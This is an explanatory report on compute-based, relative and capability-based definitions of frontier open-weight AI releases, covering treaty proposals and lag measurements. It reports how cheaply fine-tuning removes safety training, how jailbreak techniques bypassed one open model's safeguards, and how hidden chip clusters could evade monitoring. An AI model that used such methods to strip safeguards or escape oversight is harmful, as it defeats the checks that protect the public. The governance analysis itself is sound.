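# Compute-based and capability-based definitions of a frontier open-weight release

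## What is a frontier open-weight release?

In a frontier open-weight release, a developer publishes the trained parameters of one of the most advanced AI models for anyone to download. Companies and research groups release the parameters of many models, and few people object to most of these releases. But some researchers, companies and officials want to keep certain highly advanced models from public download, and they disagree about how to identify them. The criterion could be the amount of computation used in training, how close the model comes to the best one in existence, or whether it shows dangerous abilities in tests. A model restricted under one criterion may be allowed under another.

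### Weights and what publishing them does

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Training adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text well and, in later stages, behaves roughly as its developer wants. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned, which is why anyone who has the file effectively has the model.

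Most of the best-known commercial models stay on their developers' servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Users of an open-weight model can download its weights and run it on their own machines. They can then keep sensitive data on site, study the model's internals, and train it further on new examples (fine-tuning). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline.

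Publishing a model's weights has considerable benefits. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and open weights let people without that money work with them, for example to adapt one to a minority language or check a developer's claims. For models too weak to be dangerous, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

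The stronger models are contentious partly because nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or pass it on. A company that serves a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Mistakenly holding back a harmless model therefore delays its release, while mistakenly releasing a harmful one can't be undone.

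The other difficulty is that users can remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and companies that serve closed models also filter inputs and outputs and watch for abuse. Someone who downloads the weights leaves the filters out. The refusals are trained into the weights, but a little fine-tuning undoes them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and in another demonstration Yang and colleagues needed roughly one hundred examples. Those experiments used models that are now old, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that an attacker can also undo later defences in minutes, with dozens of training examples.

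Researchers have also stripped a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold, but the developer can shut down that service. The largest open-weight models take expertise and expensive hardware to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues think the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. However, one such group can strip a model's protections and republish the result for everyone else.

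### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where a token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is a rule of thumb with a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

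The European Commission's experts used a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens as one of their reference cases. The news site PPC Land gives its compute as 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the formula's result (6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²²). Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe this kind of estimate as architecture-based. They also describe a hardware-based estimate, which uses the number of chips, the hours they ran and the speed they actually reached.

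The word "active" in the formula matters because many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Active parameters are the subset of the model's total parameters used to process a given token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *Kimi K3*. If equal-sized experts held all the parameters, 50 billion would be active. The true figure is higher because every token also passes through some shared layers.

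Confusing total parameters with active parameters can change a model's legal classification. For example, a model with 1 trillion total parameters, 30 billion of them active, and 20 trillion training tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Using the total count in the formula by mistake gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times too high. That estimate exceeds both the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains, and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as a standard point for extra scrutiny.

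Total parameters still matter for running a model, because the whole file has to fit in memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. So a mixture-of-experts model can need fairly little compute to train for its size and still be far too large to run on a home computer.

### Three meanings of "frontier"

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that frontier AI has no agreed definition and lists several in use. People who argue about open weights mostly use "frontier" in one of three senses, and often switch between them.

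A model is frontier in the compute sense if it took a very large amount of computation to train. A rule based on this sense sets a compute limit and covers every model trained with more than a stated number of FLOP.

In the relative sense, a frontier model is one close to the best that exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets the boundary at one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks whether a model outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Relative limits like these could also be measured in compute or test scores. They move as the best models improve, so an unchanged model can drop off the frontier within a year. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, and it sets no threshold for parameters or compute because the boundary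 shifts as the technology does.

A frontier model can also be defined by danger, as one that can help with or carry out specified serious harms. These usually include biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. A rule based on this definition is a capability limit, and it applies regardless of how the model ranks against others or what it cost to train.

The imaginary model with 30 billion active parameters shows how these senses come apart. Suppose its developer used distillation, training it partly on the outputs of a stronger model, and that it now sits four months behind the leader on general benchmarks. Suppose also that the developer kept texts about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, and that skilled testers who fine-tuned the model still could not get useful help with a biological weapon from it. Under a compute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP the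 model is not frontier, since it used about a third of that. Under a one-year relative limit it plainly is. Under a capability limit that covers only biological weapons, it is not. Now put the pathogen texts back, and suppose the testers succeed. The last verdict flips and the other two stay exactly as they were. (The example would be harder to build for cyberattacks, because ordinary programming skill carries over into hacking.)

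*Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that its own definition would miss a system that scores poorly on general benchmarks but has dangerous abilities in a narrow field, perhaps because of unusual training data.

Definitions in use often combine these senses. EU law describes "high-impact capabilities" in relative terms, as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, but presumes systemic risk above a fixed amount of compute. Tse and colleagues also use a relative test, covering open-weight models that approach or match the current frontier, but they compare capabilities only "in risk-relevant domains." Combining the senses may be sensible, but it means that two people can both support limits on "frontier open-weight models" and have quite different lists of models in mind.

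### Training a model and publishing it

A rule against publishing a model's weights still lets the developer train the model, use it and sell access to it over the internet, while a rule against training prevents the model from existing. The publishing rule is much milder for a company that can earn money from a hosted service, but less so for a university group that cannot afford to run one.

The two rules also apply at different times, which affects the definitions they can use. A training rule applies before there is a model to test, so it has to rest on something known in advance. Planned compute is the obvious candidate, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the possibility of estimating it before development among its clear strengths. A release rule applies to a finished model, which testers can examine for general ability and dangerous capabilities. The argument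 that only compute can be known in time is therefore much weaker for a release rule, though compute may still be easier to check.

Developers can take intermediate steps between keeping a model closed and publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tried the model first in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access over the internet, and it released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Because Z.AI is describing its own conduct, the example is better evidence that the sequence is workable than that the evaluations were good.

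Governments can also intervene in the use of weights that are already published. Much of the argument in Washington in July 2026 was about this kind of intervention.

### The Washington dispute of July 2026

In 2024 the US government held that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that officials should build the capacity to monitor them and to act if the evidence changed. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised to publish the weights on 27 July (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

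Four days after the launch, Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban cutting-edge Chinese models. Officials had considered four measures the year before, but colleagues worried about stifling innovation blocked them all. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off US access without a licence, and separately drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security agencies discussed an advisory against the models. The White House considered letting American companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios's sources also described softer routes, such as procurement rules and public pressure on companies that use the models.

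None of these measures would stop Moonshot from training or publishing a model. They concern only what Americans may do with it, and Uko (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. The measures also select models by nationality, which is not one of the three senses of "frontier". A strict nationality rule would cover a weak Chinese model but exempt a far more dangerous American one.

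The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Twenty-five companies and organisations signed it, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", arguing that open weights spread the technology, preserve competition and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Shepard (2026), writing in *Fortune*, observed that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot, and that wider use of open models would help Nvidia sell chips.

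The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which leans towards the danger sense of "frontier". But they did not say when a restriction would stop being premature, and a definition has to specify that. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also an awkward standard for open-weight releases because they cannot be undone.

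Both camps had commercial interests. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Lawfare pointed out that strong open-weight models undermine those companies' business. These motives are a reason to want a definition that outsiders can check, but they do not determine whether any particular model is dangerous.

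Whether Kimi K3 counts as a frontier release depends on the definition. It ranked third on one general index of model ability, which is good reason to call it a frontier release if the term means "close to the leader". There is much less reason if the term means "dangerous in a cyberattack", because British and American government testers found its cyber abilities well below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed making market access for every model, regardless of origin, depend on tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Lambert instead considered how far a model was ahead of others. He expected little harm if even Claude Mythos, a powerful closed model from Anthropic, became downloadable that July, but saw serious risk in open weights for any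 model truly alone at the front.

The administration chose none of these definitions. It defended open-weight models in general, but accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model through covert distillation and threatened sanctions over it. Its voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, which the White House did not plan to publish, expressly left open models unrestricted once released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Policy on Chinese models remained separate and unsettled. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials at the Treasury and the White House science office have since discussed requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI.

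## How would a limit on training compute work?

The most detailed proposals for a compute limit come from people who want to stop developers from training certain models at all. These proposals set a threshold in FLOP above which training would be forbidden or supervised, and they contain little about publishing weights.

### PauseAI's limit

PauseAI is a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty against training general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless someone can guarantee their safety. A system falls under the ban if it meets any one of these conditions:

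- it has more than 10¹² (one trillion) parameters
- its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP
- its expected capabilities exceed GPT-4's

The proposal exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

The conditions don't closely match each other or their label. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a stricter draft agreement, GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute condition covers the model that was meant to mark the boundary. The parameter condition does not distinguish total parameters from active ones. The hypothetical mixture-of-experts model in the previous section has 1 trillion total parameters, 30 billion of them active. One more expert would push it over a limit on total parameters, although its training compute would still be about a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

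PauseAI (2025) revised the text in February 2025, keeping both numbers but dropping the comparison with GPT-4. The third condition now covers any model expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects. That is roughly GPT-4's score, so the threshold barely changed, but it is easier to apply because anyone can give a finished model the exam. However, the exam measures general knowledge, and a high score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Because the score is fixed, the third condition will also cover models trained with far less compute than the second one allows as training becomes more efficient.

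PauseAI's limit is only partly a compute limit. It would also allow a developer to deploy a model only after independent testers have found no dangerous capabilities in it. PauseAI adds that such tests would not be enough on their own, which is presumably why it wants limits on training as well. An international agency would approve deployments, and also new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters, which is a very small model by current standards. By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) also wanted a large enough coalition of countries to be able to veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one.

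### Other caps on compute

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap in 2023, before PauseAI's 2024 text. Their draft treaty had two thresholds. Above 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules, which might include risk assessments and outside audits. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would prohibit developing, possessing or using AI systems, so anyone who had downloaded such a model's weights would be breaking the law by keeping them. Miotti and Wasil called the thresholds imperfect proxies. Their draft provided for a review at least once a year and let each country add rules based on benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities.

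*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a milder approach that uses the compute threshold only to determine which developers come under strict oversight. Auditors would examine those developers' models, information security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could then pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

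Some newer proposals limit compute without classifying models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. It estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Such a cap might slow every developer down, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which finished models are safe to publish.

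### The MIRI draft agreement

The fullest version of a compute limit is a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. They set three thresholds:

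- Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
- Training an existing model further, with more than 10²³ FLOP, is also illegal.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval in advance and takes place under supervision.

There is no oversight below 10²² FLOP, which is enough to train a model with one billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens, by the formula in the previous section. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model with 10 billion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens for around a million dollars.

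Training runs between the thresholds are closely supervised. The developer hands over its training code, gives supervised access to its data, and estimates the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, both physically present, must approve the run in writing. They check that it uses only methods on an approved list, and officials can order a pause if the model starts to show worrying abilities. An earlier draft of *Article IV*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same three numbers but treated a run as approved if officials did not respond within 30 days, unless they extended the deadline. The later text requires explicit approval, and either government can block a medium-sized training run in any member country. The agreement's technical body can make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

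Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and a developer might try to shrink its total by switching formats. The draft therefore counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw number in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. It also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. But the 10²³ limit applies to each run, so a developer could in principle get around it by doing several runs in a row on the same model, although the inspectors could refuse the later ones.

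### How the authors chose the numbers

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Forecasts usually rely on scaling laws, which are formulas that use a model's training compute to predict how well it will predict text it has not seen. It is hard to connect that measure to abilities that matter in the real world. Scaling laws also assume that training methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

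The authors therefore compare the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the sensible thing is to brake. They think the leading models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns them, but might have been close. Companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning an automated AI researcher for March 2028. So the authors set the limit far below the compute used to train the leading models of the time, and a little below that used for some models close behind. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

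MIRI calls the result a gamble, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to build a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts. The second is that 10²² FLOP is not enough even with better methods developed illegally afterwards.

The margin is thinner than it looks, because the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, according to the estimate the authors use, and they suspect the true rate is higher. They imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after they wrote. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ in 2025, which is more than either of those two models used. The authors take this kind of progress into account when they explain why they set the limit so low. But the limit is "below the frontier" only by the standard of 2025,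 and it would need to be lower if the agreement were signed late.

The draft also bans some research, because if methods kept improving under a fixed limit, home computers could eventually train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. They say they dislike this part of their plan. It weakens the claim that a compute limit is a simple rule about a single number, since they think the limit would keep working only if governments also restricted research.

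### The case for counting operations

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they settle for limiting compute because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and finding out afterwards may be too late. A developer can work out the size of a training run before it begins, so it can't easily cross a compute limit by accident, whereas a finished model might have unexpected capabilities.

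There is a further advantage, which also applies to finished models. What a model can do is not settled when training ends. Someone may discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it much better at a dangerous task, and the draft keeps officials watching for exactly this. A test result is therefore provisional, and it also depends on how hard the tester tried. Training compute is a fact about the past, and if the records are honest, nobody's later ingenuity will change it. (This cuts the other way as well. If new techniques make a model more dangerous without any more training, a compute limit will not register the change.)

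A compute limit covers models that might be dangerous in ways nobody has anticipated, provided that the danger grows roughly with scale. A capability limit covers only the harms on its list, and testers have to know what they are looking for. Supporters of a compute limit regard this breadth as its main purpose, while critics consider it the main drawback because the limit also catches models that pose no danger.

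Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the pacing of AI development in terms of when models reach a given capability level.

### Checking chips and data centres

The greatest strength of a compute limit is that treaty partners who distrust each other can check whether it is being followed. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. For chips already in circulation, governments could require owners to report them, then check the reports against sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers.

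The draft requires the owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Under realistic but optimistic conditions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed they reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

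Inspectors must also be able to tell training from ordinary use. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run one. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let a company run an existing model but not train a new one. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. None of this requires anyone to trust the developer's safety tests or look at the model.

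The obvious way to cheat is to use a hidden cluster. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, observes that almost any restriction on the inputs to AI research can be evaded this way, because a cheat can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The following table extends the draft's arithmetic to larger clusters and includes the authors' estimates of how hard each would be to find.

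| H100 chips in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the cluster would be to find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Probably too small to monitor reliably |
| 100 | 4 months | Around the point where finding it becomes quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Likely to be fairly easy |

Someone with 100 chips, worth perhaps $3 million, could therefore break the main limit in four months with a fair chance of escaping notice. The same cluster would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. So a lower limit gives a larger margin of safety but makes violations harder to catch. MIRI acknowledges this trade-off and decided not to give ease of monitoring much weight. The argument from verification supports a much higher limit than the one MIRI chose.

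Research is even harder to police. By one estimate, the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could develop a new training method without leaving much trace.

Precedent gives some support to a numerical cap. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and a number left less room for argument than a description would have. However, the MIRI talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* points out that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most AI. It adds that in AI, the more powerful systems are both more useful and more dangerous.

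### Open weights under a training ban

The draft agreement contains no separate rule against publishing a model's weights. It doesn't need one for future frontier models, because the limit on training compute would prevent developers from training them.

The ban also stops models that a company intends to keep on its own servers, so it is far broader than someone worried only about open weights would need. Most people in the Washington dispute of July 2026 were arguing about something much narrower.

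The draft would let a developer train a model below the limit, say with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, under supervision and then publish its weights. Inspectors would see the training data and could pause the run, but the draft doesn't require the finished model to be tested for dangerous capabilities before release. PauseAI's proposal is stricter. If publishing weights counts as deployment, as it surely should, independent testers would have to approve even a small model first.

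Governments could also apply a compute limit only to release, letting developers train any model but not publish the weights of one trained with more than a certain number of FLOP. Knowing the compute in advance would be of little benefit under such a rule, since testers could examine the finished model. The rule would also be harder to enforce, because nobody can calculate training compute from the weights alone. A downloaded file shows how many parameters a model has, but not how many tokens its developer trained it on. Officials would need records from the data centre, which they might not get for a model from a country outside the agreement.

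### Models already in harmless use

The natural objection to a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP is that many models have already passed it without disaster. Scher and colleagues put the number at 50 to 100 in mid-2025. People use these models every day to write code and translate documents, so a rule that groups them with superintelligence seems too broad.

The authors reply that nobody would lose existing models, because the agreement permits the use of any model created before it takes effect, however much compute went into it. Their reason is practical, since many of the weights are public and no government could prevent people from using them. A ban on possession, like the one in the 2023 draft treaty, would make offenders of everyone who had downloaded such a model but do little to remove the copies. The authors think governments can prevent substantial further training, and the 10²³ limit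 is meant to do that.

Owners of old models could still do a good deal of training under that limit. For a model with 30 billion active parameters, 10²³ FLOP is enough for more than 500 billion tokens of further training, which should be plenty to keep its knowledge up to date. But the limit also allows misuse, because removing a model's safeguards might take fine-tuning on a million tokens at most. For the same model, that requires about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of the level at which supervision begins. The draft does nothing about modified copies of models that are already public, and no compute limit could do much about them.

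The rule on clusters would also affect how people run the largest open-weight models, because it covers memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, which is too little to hold Kimi K3 at 2.8 terabytes. Anyone running it entirely on AI chips would therefore need a cluster big enough to require monitoring. The largest open-weight models would stay legal, but most serious use of them would move to monitored facilities.

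The reply addresses users' concerns better than developers'. A company whose harmless model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could go on selling it but could not train a successor from scratch at the same scale. MIRI argues that the danger begins somewhere above today's models, that nobody knows where, and that guessing too high could lead to human extinction. It does not claim that the company's successor model would be dangerous. MIRI says that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and it accepts that its plan gives up valuable uses of AI and imposes costs on industry. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller, or who worries mainly about terrorists misusing published models, has much less reason to accept those losses. MIRI is not attached to the exact compute limit and expects negotiators to revise it.

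Scher and colleagues' leniency towards existing models also depends on their judgement that the models of 2025 were not dangerous enough to need controls on their use. They warn that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, a limit on training will no longer be enough, and governments will have to control use as well, with far more intrusive monitoring. That would be difficult for closed models and might be impossible for a model whose weights were already public. Every strong open-weight release before the agreement takes effect adds to the models that it would leave in circulation.

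## How would a limit relative to the leading model work?

A relative limit moves with the leading model, so it does not need the regular revisions that a fixed compute limit does. The permitted distance from that model can be set as a factor of training compute or a number of months. The narrowest version covers only open-weight models that equal or beat the best closed model.

### Distance from the largest training run

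*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses the term "frontier-connected thresholds" for rules based on the largest training run, and sketches how one could work. A regulator would identify the largest run to date. For the next three months, the rule would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Then the regulator would check again.

Suppose the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a distance of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), the rule covers every new model trained with more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning also consider distances of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) and one and a half (about 32), which would set the line at roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company then trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the one-order line moves up to 2 × 10²⁶. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP is covered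 before the update, but an identical one trained afterwards is not.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models such rules would cover. Using a database of notable AI models, they worked out how developers divided compute between large and small models from 2017 to 2023. They then projected total compute forward and ran 1,000 simulations. The table gives the median number of new models each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

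| Distance from the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within 1 order of magnitude | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within 1.5 orders of magnitude | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

With a limit relative to the leading model, the median forecasts of how many models would be covered hardly change. With a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the median forecast rises from 45 models in total at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, so a regulator with a fixed staff would find the relative limit much easier to administer.

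Most of this stability follows from how the forecast works, though. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of a year's training compute, and all the models within a factor of ten of it, including the largest, take 90%. Together they use 90/16 ≈ 5.6 times as much compute as the largest run. If the average model in the group uses 40% as much compute as the largest, the group has 5.6/0.4 = 14 members. Total compute cancels out, so the count stays the same however fast the industry grows. The count changes if the largest run's share changes, and the simulations let that share vary from about 5% to 50%, which helps explain the wide intervals. The actual count within one order of magnitude was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

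A steady count of covered models is convenient for regulators, but it doesn't show that the rule covers the right ones. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between a fixed and a relative limit depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

The more immediate problem for open-weight models is that a relative compute limit may not cover a model that performs about as well as the leader but used far less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI's closed model Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure it labels speculative, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later and used about 1/86 of the compute, yet the two have almost the same score on Epoch's index of general ability. If the limit had been set relative to Grok 4,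 even the widest of Kumar and Manning's three rules would not have covered Kimi K2.5.

### Distance in months

A rule could ignore compute and require the developer of an open-weight model to wait until a closed model of equal ability had been available for, say, six months. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that it matched on a general index of ability (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). A six-month rule would have made Moonshot wait about four more months.

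In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, took a position closer to the narrowest kind of relative limit. It considered open-sourcing models at the current frontier dangerous and wanted to stop developers from pushing the frontier of open models further. It did not want to recall models already in circulation, which it agreed was impossible. The legal definition it first proposed was much broader than that aim. One criterion covered models trained on more than a trillion tokens, and a critic pointed out that this would include Meta's Llama 2 and potentially thousands of modified versions. The group dropped that criterion but still defended a broad definition, because it wanted the government to have authority over any model that might be dangerous, with a fast exemption for those that clearly weren't.

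The usual argument for setting the limit at the leading model's level is that a release adds little danger when customers can already buy an equally capable model. (The next section discusses this idea, called marginal risk.) But downloaded weights come without a closed model's filters and monitoring. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but the result is unsurprising because users can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals. An open-weight model that only equals a closed one may therefore still help attackers in ways the closed one does not.

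### Measuring the lag on general tests

A rule set in months requires someone to measure the lag between open and closed models. Raschka's method is the simplest. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The lag at release is the time between the two models' release dates. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

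After that, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Its lag had grown from 64 days to 93, so it could fairly be described as two or three months behind, depending on the date used. A release rule would presumably use the lag on the day of publication.

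Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It also allowed for error in the scores, counting an open-weight model as caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found an average of three months.

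Another approach uses the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) fits trends to such data from the evaluation group METR and finds a lag of about 4.4 months.

### Measuring the lag on hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, is a more detailed study of a single dangerous capability. It compares two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

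AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, exploiting websites and breaking cryptography. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest 8 require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

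AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. On a network called The Last Ones, a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders at hacking.

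The headline figure of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test, because it was the stronger of the two open-weight models. AISI had measured six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models from 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though well below the strongest closed American models.

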